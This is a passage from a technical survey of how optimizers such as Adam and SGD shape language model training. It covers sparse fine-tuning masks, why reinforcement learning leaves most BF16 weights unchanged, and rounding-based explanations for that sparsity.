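In a further experiment, Kunstner and colleagues separated the effect of the step's length from that of its direction. They froze the lower layers of a small transformer at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. Normalized gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length, helped somewhat. Sign descent, which also changes the direction by making all coordinates equal in size, helped much more and came close to Adam. A single adaptive learning rate for the entire model would therefore not fix the problem.

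They do not claim that class frequency is the only reason Adam does better. Rare words in the input may also slow the learning of embeddings, and depth and other architectural features may matter too. Their derivation covers only the output layer. They suggest that hidden weights that respond to rare patterns could be affected in the same way, but they have not tested this.

### Simple and rich solutions

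Adam also changes which solution training reaches. In linear classification, gradient descent converges to the direction of the separator with the smallest Euclidean norm. Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that Adam instead converges to the direction of the one whose largest weight is smallest. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues examined this difference in a nonlinear network in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025).

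Their main example uses two-dimensional points. One class forms a cluster on the left, centered at $(-0.375, 0)$, and the other forms two clusters on the right, centered at $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$. All three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well on its own, but the best boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the left cluster.

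They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on this problem. With gradient descent, all the neurons lined up with the horizontal axis, so the network used only one coordinate and its decision boundary was a straight line. With Adam, the neurons settled in three directions (left, diagonally up and diagonally down), and the boundary was bent.

The gradient formula that Vasudeva and colleagues derived shows why. For a neuron that favors the right-hand class and points 10 degrees above the horizontal, the vertical part of the gradient on these clusters is only about 3% as large as the horizontal part, because the upper and lower clusters pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Gradient descent moves the neuron in these proportions, so it turns toward the horizontal, whereas sign descent moves it equally far in both coordinates, so it turns toward the diagonal. In this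 example, the optimizer must preserve the gradient's concentration in one coordinate for the solution to use only that coordinate.

Their proofs cover gradient flow and sign descent, assuming infinite data, a fixed second layer and a simplified loss. The difference between the two methods therefore does not depend on minibatch noise. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary like the one from sign descent has a lower test error than the straight one. Their analysis of Adam with momentum is limited to clusters of vanishing width and an infinitely wide network.

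SGD's preference for simple solutions can help or hurt, depending on the data. In the sparse regression problems used to study diagonal networks, only a few coefficients mattered by design, so a preference for few features was correct. The preference can hurt when the easiest feature is a shortcut that works only in the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on digits with a colored patch that matched the label, and reversed the match in the test set. Networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD. Adam also had better accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples in four standard benchmarks, two of images and two of text.

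Vasudeva and colleagues note that simplicity can help when the test data resemble the training data, and they do not argue that Adam's solutions are always better. In diagonal networks with label noise, Adam tends to find sparser solutions than SGD does, so it does not always lead to solutions with more features.

### Choosing which weights to fine-tune

Some researchers tried to save memory and storage by fine-tuning only the weights of a pretrained model that had large gradients, using a mask to freeze the rest. Unlike top-k compression, this directly tests whether updating a small set of weights is enough to fine-tune the model.

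Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, chose weights by the diagonal Fisher. For parameter $i$ and $N$ examples, it is

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x_n)} \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x_n)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

The outputs $y$ come from the model itself. Replacing them with the correct labels gives the empirical Fisher, which is the average squared gradient of each example's loss. Both versions square gradients before averaging them, so examples that pull a weight in opposite directions don't cancel, as they can in the squared gradient of a whole batch. The two versions gave nearly identical scores, so Sung and colleagues used the empirical one, which takes less computation. They needed only 32 examples to find a mask that worked as well as any.

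*Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SIFT, a method that selects the weights with the largest gradients on the first batch for fine-tuning. In one layer of RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, the top 1% of gradient coordinates held 99% of the gradient norm. The task was MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. With random starting weights, the same layer's gradient was spread much more evenly, and its largest values were about a hundredth the size. In the pretrained model, the top 1% of coordinates from the first batch kept most of their share of the gradient norm on later batches, but they lost more of it when training started from scratch.

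Guo, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Extreme Sparsity*, found that about 0.1% of the weights in the linear layers of Llama2-7B accounted for about half of the squared gradient norm. The later version of the paper, *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Transferable Static Sparsity* (Guo, Long and colleagues, 2025), gives a range of 0.1% to 1%.

| Work | Model and tasks | Weights trained | Average score | Average score, all weights trained |
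|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | BERT-large, GLUE language tasks | 0.5% | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Song, Li and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, GLUE language tasks | 0.2% | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama2-7B, eight language tasks | 0.1% | 75.3 | 73.1 |

The first two rows exclude the small output classifier, which the researchers trained in full. The third row uses estimated gradients for both scores.

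The advantage of choosing weights by gradient size rather than at random varied. Training a random 0.5% of BERT-large's weights gave an average score of 76.8, about six points below the Fisher mask. Most of the gap came from three tasks. On one of them, CoLA, which tests judgments of grammar, the random mask scored 43.2 and the Fisher mask 61.6. Random selection came closer in the SIFT experiments, scoring 83.8 against 85.9 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, and 89.5 against 90.4 on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. The random masks did much worse when they contained very few weights. Gradient size is therefore a good guide to which weights to train, but training weights with smaller gradients can often work nearly as well.

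SIFT kept less of the benefit on larger models. Llama-7B scored 32.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. After tuning, it scored 42.0 with all its weights trainable and 40.7 with about 5% of them trainable.

As in the earlier ten-coordinate example, the top coordinates matter less under Adam than the 99% figure suggests. If 1% of coordinates hold 99% of the squared gradient norm and the entries within each group have equal magnitude, the top 1% account for 99% of the first-order decrease in loss under SGD, but only half of the decrease on Adam's first step.

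### Masks need a pretrained model

A fixed mask worked much less well without pretraining. When Sung and colleagues trained ResNet-34 from scratch on CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training reached 93.9% accuracy. Training only a fixed 0.5% of the weights, chosen by Fisher information at the start, reached 78.5%. Choosing a new 0.5% after every pass through the data raised this to 90.5%, and a fixed 10% reached 93.0%. Fisher information is therefore a poor guide, early in training from scratch, to which weights will matter later.

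Song, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which they think brings the model close to good solutions for many tasks, so that most dimensions become redundant. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it comes mostly from plots of the loss and the gradient. Guo and colleagues point to related work, which found that some fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. In that regime, the gradients of the model's outputs barely change, so a mask chosen before fine-tuning will still be good at the end.

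Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the mask from general web text instead of the task's data. Its overlap with the weights that had the largest gradients on the actual tasks was more than 20 times that of a mask chosen by weight size. When they trained 0.1% of the weights, the web-text mask performed almost as well as one chosen from the task's own gradients.

### Why fewer weights can give a better score

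The score for Llama2-7B was higher with 0.1% of the weights trained than with all of them, but this does not show that the other weights were harmful. Guo and colleagues used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient without computing any derivatives. It adds a small random change to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z$$

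Here $z$ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers and $\epsilon$ is small. The estimate equals the true gradient on average, but its squared length is on average about $d$ times that of the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of weights changed. Nearly all of the estimate is noise, so training must take tiny steps.

Changing only $k$ weights removes most of the noise. If those weights hold a share $c$ of the squared gradient norm, the bound on the number of training steps is proportional to $k/c$ instead of $d$, the total number of weights. With 0.1% of the weights and half of the squared norm, the bound is 500 times smaller. For a given $k$, the best mask is the one with the largest $c$, so the bound is lowest when the gradient is concentrated in a few weights. In the tests, every kind of mask that covered 10% of the weights, even a random one, beat training all of them. Below 1%, only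 the mask of high-gradient weights kept its performance.

Later work has kept the approach but not settled how to choose the weights. Ran, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Non-IID Drift in Zeroth-Order Federated LLM Fine-Tuning with Transferable Sparsity*, reuse one fixed, extremely sparse set of weights to train a model across many devices with different data. Wang, Chen and Tang, in *CurvZO*, choose weights using estimates of curvature. *Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, a method taken from research on removing weights.

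With true gradients, training all the weights of Llama2-7B gave higher averages on the same eight tasks, 78.6 with SGD and 82.3 with Adam. Both optimizers averaged 82.3 on Mistral-7B, and SGD beat Adam on OPT-6.7B, 78.6 to 76.5. SGD's disadvantage in pretraining therefore does not consistently carry over to fine-tuning. One possible reason is that these tasks require short answers from a small set of words, so the model has few rare words left to learn.

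## 2025: reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

The mask experiments froze most of a model's weights before fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers studied reinforcement learning that could change every weight and found that most stored weights kept their original values.

### Models before and after training

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared publicly released language models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. In three of them, PPO, GRPO and PRIME, the model writes new answers throughout training. The other four, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, are forms of preference training, which uses a fixed collection of answers labeled as better or worse. All the models were stored in BF16. The main analysis counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after differed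 by at most 0.00001, and they repeated the count in an appendix with smaller tolerances.

| Algorithm | Training data | Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model's new answers | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | Model's new answers | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PRIME | Model's new answers | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |
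| DPO | Fixed answers | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Fixed answers | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Fixed answers | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| ORPO | Fixed answers | Mistral 7B (beta) | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| SimPO | Fixed answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.4% | 71.0% |

In the main analysis, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. One ORPO model, reported only in the appendix, fell below this range at 53.2%. The paper's main table gives 86.5% for the SimPO model, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a different SimPO model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO.

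Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in two Tulu 3 models and Eurus-2. The same models went through the other kind of training in the next stage, which was DPO for Tulu 3 and PRIME for Eurus-2.

### Sparse changes of full rank

The changes were spread across layers. In a DPO model and a PRIME model, nearly all weight matrices had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalization, whose weights hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same exception in other models. It also reports few changes in the embedding table and the output layer after reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed the output layer substantially.

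Subtracting a weight matrix's old values from its new ones gives a change matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, in four models, these matrices had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Sparsity and low rank are separate properties. Changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries, but the change has rank 1,000. Conversely, a low-rank change, such as a rank-one gradient step or an update from a fine-tuning method like LoRA, can alter every weight.

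Rounding can also turn a dense, low-rank change into a sparse one of full rank. Suppose a training run adds 0.003 to every entry of this matrix and then stores the result in BF16:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The optimizer's change has rank one, because every entry changes by the same amount. BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 rounds back to 1. Near 0.1 they are about 0.0005 apart, so those two entries do change, by about 0.0029. The stored change is zero on the diagonal and 0.0029 elsewhere, so half its entries are zero and it has rank two. One therefore cannot infer the rank of the optimizer's change from the rank of the stored change.

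### Data close to the model's own output

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested several possible causes. Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, and gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient. Either could plausibly keep weights unchanged by restraining training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO left 69.8% of its weights unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. The researchers concluded that clipping also matters little, but the figures they give are only for the penalty.

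In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell early in training and then leveled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged, so the number of steps alone does not determine the share.

The most important factor in their tests was whether the training text was near-policy, meaning close to what the model itself would write. They reasoned that a model needs to change little to learn from text that it already gives high probability.

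| Training | Near-policy data | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, on selected answers that the model keeps rewriting | Yes | 69.4% |
| Supervised, on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | No | 6.8% and 7.7% |

In this comparison, supervised training can be sparse and DPO can be dense, so the choice of method alone does not determine how sparse the updates are. The comparison is not fully controlled because such experiments are expensive, and Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public models, whose training can differ in other ways, including the learning rate. Mukherjee and Peng later described sparsity more cautiously, as associated with near-policy data, in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*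 (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026).

### A tolerance that misreads small weights

In *The Path Not Taken* (November 2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues objected to the fixed tolerance. The spacing between neighboring BF16 numbers grows with their size. It is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0000076 between about 0.001 and 0.002. A weight of 0.001 can therefore move to the next BF16 number and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 also counts as unchanged, although more than a hundred BF16 numbers lie between those values.

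When both models are in BF16, this error can only overstate the unchanged share. If the weights have higher precision, the share can also be understated. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the tolerance, but BF16 rounds both to 1024.

*The Path Not Taken* replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight counts as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

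where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after training. BF16 numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart, and the larger of any two is less than $2^{e+1}$, so two different ones differ by more than $2^{-8}$, or 0.39%, of the larger. Only identical BF16 values can pass a test at 0.1%.

By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36.3% to 91.7% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The most informative comparison is between two models that both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

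The range for reinforcement learning is lower because both the measure and the models changed. In the earlier table, a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to an exact comparison, cuts the KTO figure from 96.0% to 71.8% and the PPO figure from 80.8% to 52.5%, but hardly changes the GRPO figure. At that tolerance, the figures for the original models range from 50.4% (ORPO) to 87.6%. The lowest figures in *The Path Not Taken* come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where a run of more than 3,000 steps on mixed tasks left only 38.4% of weights unchanged.

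Later measurements of the same public models sometimes disagree. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, *The Path Not Taken* reports that 53.8% of weights were unchanged. Both Wu and colleagues and Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, report 77.4%. Yu and colleagues rounded the released DeepScaleR weights from FP32 to BF16 before comparing. The 0.1% test, applied to unrounded FP32 weights, would count many changes too small for BF16 to record, which may explain the gap.

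After the correction, reinforcement learning still tended to leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it always leaves at least two-thirds unchanged no longer held. Wu and colleagues found that 46.5% to 85.7% of weights were unchanged in seven models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 2.3% to 60.4% after supervised fine-tuning, so the two ranges overlap.

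### A teacher for every token

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in both their data and the amount of feedback they provide. A typical reinforcement learning run gives one score for a whole answer, while supervised fine-tuning gives a target for every token. If sparse feedback caused sparse weight changes, adding feedback on every token should make the changes dense.

On-policy distillation tests this. A student model writes an answer and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token of it. The student trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token, as in supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues measured seven distilled models and found 63.7% to 83.0% of weights unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001. An exact comparison gave 62.2% to 82.4%, so the tolerance made little difference.

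They also trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student in two ways with each of two teachers. Both teachers had started from the same model as the student and then gone through reinforcement learning. In the supervised runs, the student learned from answers the teacher had written in advance.

| Training of the same starting model | Length of the change, relative to the weights | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
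| Supervised, DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 26.6% |
| Distillation, DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.05% | 83.0% |
| Supervised, JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 29.0% |
| Distillation, JustRL as teacher | 0.12% | 69.8% |
| Reinforcement learning that produced DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning that produced JustRL | 0.50% | 34.7% |

These results show that sparse changes do not require infrequent feedback. They also show that a student can change few of its weights even when its teacher, in this case JustRL, had changed about two-thirds of its own.

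Rank does not separate the methods, because the typical change matrix had full rank after all three kinds of training. The methods differed in how evenly they spread the change over directions. With DeepScaleR as teacher, the 16 strongest directions of the typical change matrix held 28.7% of its squared size after distillation and 15.3% after supervised training. Yu and colleagues then kept only the strongest 1% of directions in each matrix and rescaled them to restore the matrix's original size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the starting model scored 29.2%, the distilled model 39.4% and its reduced version 41.5%, so the distilled model's gain lay mostly in a few directions. The same reduction lowered the supervised model's score from 38.3% to 1.7%. The rescaling may have contributed to that drop, because it enlarges the remaining directions more when they hold a smaller share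 of the change.

Differences in training settings complicate the table's comparison with supervised training. The supervised runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times that of the distillation runs, and made three passes through the data instead of one, in smaller batches. Either the higher learning rate or the larger number of updates could change more weights.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, removed this problem by varying only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Teachers with 8 billion parameters trained 1-billion-parameter students for 150 steps on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85.3% to 89.6% of weights were unchanged, and at 0.00005, 51.9% to 60.0% were. At equal learning rates, teacher-written text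 always left at least as many weights unchanged as student-written text.

This is strong evidence that the changes can be sparse even when the student does not write the training text. It is weaker evidence against the near-policy explanation, because each teacher came from the same model family as its student, so its text may already have been close to what the student would write. The learning rate alone does not explain the sparsity either. Supervised runs by Yu and colleagues used the same rate of 0.00001 and left less than a third of the weights unchanged, after at least 2,800 steps in one case.

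### Stored values and gradients

All the figures for whole training runs come from comparing the stored weights in the first and last versions of a model. This comparison can't show why a weight kept its stored value. Its gradient may have been zero throughout, its steps may have canceled out, or they may have been too small to change the value in BF16.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 saved versions from the PRIME run. About 20% of the weights changed and stayed changed, 8% changed and later returned, and 72% had the same value in every version. On average, 7% of the weights differed between one version and the next. If each interval had changed a random 7%, only about a quarter of the weights would have kept their value through 20 intervals, so many of the same weights changed repeatedly. The paper describes the 72% as untouched, but the comparison establishes only that their stored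 values were the same in every saved version.

*The Path Not Taken* disputes the idea that these weights had zero gradients. In its experiments, raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. A weight whose gradient is always zero would not change at any learning rate, so many of the unchanged weights must have had non-zero gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky also found almost no exact zeros in the gradients they measured, which supports this conclusion.

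*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that the sparsity arose when the training program rounded FP32 weights to BF16, and was weak in the FP32 weights, in five reinforcement learning setups with a 30-billion-parameter model. With rounding to FP8, an 8-bit format, more than 99.9% of the weights stayed the same after an update.

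## 2025 and 2026: rounding, optimizer and model geometry as causes

In 2025 and 2026, researchers offered four explanations for why reinforcement learning leaves so many stored weights unchanged: the rounding of weights to BF16, the optimizer's treatment of small gradients, the structure a model acquires in pretraining, and the weak influence of most weights on the model's output. Each explanation comes with experiments, but some experiments fit more than one explanation.

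### Steps too small for BF16

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they used FP32 weights. *The Path Not Taken* notes that this did not improve the models' performance. Miahi and Belilovsky worked out why BF16 hides so many changes.

Training programs usually add each optimizer step to an FP32 copy of the weight, so the BF16 value changes only when that copy passes the midpoint between two BF16 numbers. A copy that starts exactly on a BF16 number must move half the gap to the next one, and the gap doubles at every power of two. The table shows how many steps this takes if Adam moves the weight in the same direction by the learning rate, 0.000003, at every step.

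| Weight near | Gap between BF16 numbers | Half the gap | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 163 |

Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five language models and found median absolute values between 0.010 and 0.018. Between 95% and 98% of the weights were larger than about 0.0008, roughly the size below which a single training step is enough to change a weight's rounded value.

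Some of Adam's steps exceed the learning rate, but at the default settings none can be longer than ten times the learning rate. This is because every past gradient counts at least a hundredth as much in Adam's average of squared gradients as in its average of gradients, so the square root of the first average is at least a tenth of the size of the second. Miahi and Belilovsky tried to approach this limit with 100,000 tiny gradients followed by a series of large ones, and reached 6.6 times the learning rate. Even a step of ten times the learning rate cannot change a weight above 0.0078 that starts on a BF16 number, and more than half of the weights in all five models are larger than that.

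The start of training directly tested the effect of the learning rate, which rose from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. The share of BF16 values that stayed the same from one step to the next fell from nearly 100% to about 98%, then recovered to between 99% and 99.5%. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning has to use rates at which rounding leaves most BF16 values unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates.

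### Steps that cancel

Rounding cannot keep a steadily moving weight unchanged for a whole run, because the steps add up in the FP32 copy. If 400 steps of 0.000003 all went in the same direction, a weight of 0.02 would move 0.0012, about ten times the gap between neighboring BF16 values. If the direction of each step were random, the weight would typically end up 0.00006 from its starting value, about half a gap. Most weights can therefore keep their stored values through a long run only if their steps largely cancel.

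Several measurements suggest that Adam's steps are often much shorter than the learning rate. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that kept FP32 copies of the weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 0.6% of the BF16 weights changed at each step. If every weight always moved by the full learning rate, a weight of median size would change at about 2.5% of steps, and smaller weights would change more often, so typical steps must have been much shorter. Adam's steps shrink when gradients keep changing sign.

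*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam's running average of past gradients with the next gradient, 50 steps into training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where past gradients gave almost no indication of the next one. Steps that keep the same direction would add up and change many more stored values, which could be one reason supervised fine-tuning changes more weights. The evidence is limited because the parameters with the largest gradients dominate the cosine and the comparison covers one model at one step.

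Many of the changes that survive rounding also reverse earlier changes or affect the same weights again. For example, a weight whose FP32 copy lies close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers can flip back and forth between them. If each step changed a random 1% of BF16 values, about 27% would differ after 32 steps, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 3% did. Changes still accumulate slowly. Wu and colleagues compared checkpoints from PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell.

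### Sending only the changed weights

Miahi and Belilovsky used the sparsity to reduce network traffic. In many reinforcement learning systems, one machine trains the model while others use it to write answers, and the machines that write answers regularly need the latest weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in BF16. Their method, PULSESync, sends only what has changed:

1. The trainer compares the BF16 weights before and after an update.
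2. It lists the position and new value of each weight that changed, and writes each position as the distance from the previous one to save space.
3. It compresses the list with a standard compression program and sends it.
4. The receiving machine writes the new values over the old ones.

The list contains new values, not differences, so no rounding error builds up on the receiving machine. Checksums after every transfer confirmed that the two sets of BF16 weights were identical. In training runs over the public internet with two 7-billion-parameter models, the average upload was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full model. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.000003, more weights change, and the upload was about 79 times smaller than the full model.

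PULSESync does not need the error-feedback memory top-k compression relies on, because the trainer's FP32 copy already keeps every small step. Error feedback becomes necessary when several trainers exchange updates. In a second method, PULSELoCo, each of four trainers takes four or eight Adam steps alone. It then sends only the accumulated changes that are large enough to alter a BF16 value and saves the rest for the next exchange. The trainers sent 3.6% to 5.2% of the values, and for a 7-billion-parameter model each upload shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Final accuracy matched that of sending everything. Accuracy sometimes lagged at the first few checkpoints, which Miahi and Belilovsky attribute to saved changes that had not yet built up enough to send.

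### Reinforcement learning with plain SGD

Miahi and Belilovsky attributed the sparsity to Adam's short steps but did not test other optimizers. Mukherjee and colleagues did, and found that plain SGD changed far fewer weights than Adam. They used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models and a Llama model on mathematics problems with AdamW, plain SGD, RMSProp, and SGD with momentum. Of AdamW's two components, RMSProp keeps the rescaling of each gradient coordinate, and SGD with momentum keeps the momentum.

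| Optimizer | Average score, 8B model | Unchanged, 8B model | Average score, 1.7B model | Unchanged, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5 | 91.3% | 58.2 | 91.1% |
| RMSProp (rescaling only) | 71.1 | 86.5% | 59.0 | 86.4% |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3 | 99.99% | 57.7 | 99.94% |
| Plain SGD | 70.0 | 99.99% | 56.8 | 99.94% |

The scores average six tests, two of which have only 30 problems each, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The differences in sparsity are much clearer. The two optimizers that rescale gradients changed roughly a tenth of the weights, while the two that don't changed almost none. Across mathematics, coding and synthetic reasoning tasks, Mukherjee and colleagues report that SGD changed 0.02% to 0.46% of weights. On coding tasks, SGD scored about 8 points higher than AdamW when each model had one attempt per problem. After 500 steps on the synthetic tasks, which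 get harder as the model improves, SGD had left 99.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 86.7% for AdamW, and scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower.

They conjecture that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. They used a learning rate of 0.000001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. If two weights near 0.02 have steady gradients of 0.00001 and 0.000001, Adam moves both by about 0.000001 per step, so each needs about 61 steps to reach a new BF16 value. SGD moves the first weight by the same amount but the second by only 0.0000001, so the second needs about 610 steps. In a run of 270 steps, the second weight's stored value changes under Adam but not under SGD.

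This comparison also depends on the learning rates, so the figure of 99.99% of weights unchanged is not a fixed property of SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated Adam's effective rate for each parameter by dividing its learning rate by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Most of these effective rates were between 1 and 10. SGD's rate of 0.1 was lower than nearly all of them, so it moved nearly all weights less than Adam did. SGD also reached a comparable reward at a rate of 1, where the same gradients would produce steps ten times as large and more of those steps would be large enough not to be rounded away.

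The way they counted changes probably makes SGD's updates look sparser than they are. They kept the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, which can miss changes to weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude. In each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, at least 5% of the weights were below 0.0016, and these small weights also change most easily. The true share of changed weights under SGD could therefore be many times 0.02%, although the count misses small changes under AdamW too.

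In pretraining, SGD is slow because rare words produce small gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has less need for Adam's rescaling, because the standard deviation of typical gradient size across parameters was 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. But the standard deviation also falls if all gradients shrink by the same factor, which makes no difference to Adam, and their own effective learning rates still varied about a thousandfold across parameters. The matching test scores of SGD and AdamW are better evidence, since they show that the additional weights AdamW changed brought no consistent gain, at least on these tasks.

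### Three gates

*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding only reveals an underlying bias in the updates. It proposes that updates pass through three "gates": reinforcement learning limits how much the model's behavior can change in one step, the structure of the pretrained model determines where that change goes, and BF16 rounding hides changes too small to store.

The first gate concerns KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

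$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F\, \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output responds to each direction of change. Reinforcement learning algorithms keep the KL divergence of each step small, either with an explicit penalty or by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. If $F$ is at least $\mu$ in every direction that the step uses, a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence means that the step can be no longer than about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$.

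This limit is weak in directions that hardly affect the output. With $K = 0.005$, a step can be 0.01 long in a direction where $F$ is 100, but 1 long where $F$ is 0.01. The first gate therefore limits changes in behavior more than changes in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those whose outputs have the smallest KL divergence from the original model's. Such a solution could still change every weight slightly.

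The locations of the changed weights are evidence for the second gate. *The Path Not Taken* compares five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs and each weight matrix in one layer, it divides the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. The average was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 if the same numbers of changes had been placed at random. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns. Within a single run, the pattern of stripes stayed similar from step 240 to step 1,200 as more weights changed.

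Reinforcement learning tended to change small weights and avoid "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. It also hardly rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them more. The theorems behind the model-geometry explanation show that any sufficiently small change leaves those directions nearly intact, but not that reinforcement learning directs changes away from the principal weights. The difference could therefore come from the size of the changes alone.

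Rounding could produce much of this pattern. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights were easy to change in each. Rows of unusually small weights would produce stripes, and principal weights are harder to change if they are large. The random baseline treats all weights as equally likely to change. A baseline that took weight size into account would show how much of the overlap is left to attribute to the second gate.

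### Scrambling two layers

*The Path Not Taken* also reports an experiment in which researchers altered the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model before training it, without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a list of numbers for each attention head, and another takes that list as input. The researchers rotated both matrices in the same way, which changes their entries but not the result. In one of the two layers, they also reordered the heads.

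They then compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two scrambled layers and stayed high in the others. They regard this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure determines where updates go. The result does rule out explanations in which the location depends only on the training data or on a weight's position in its matrix, because neither changed.

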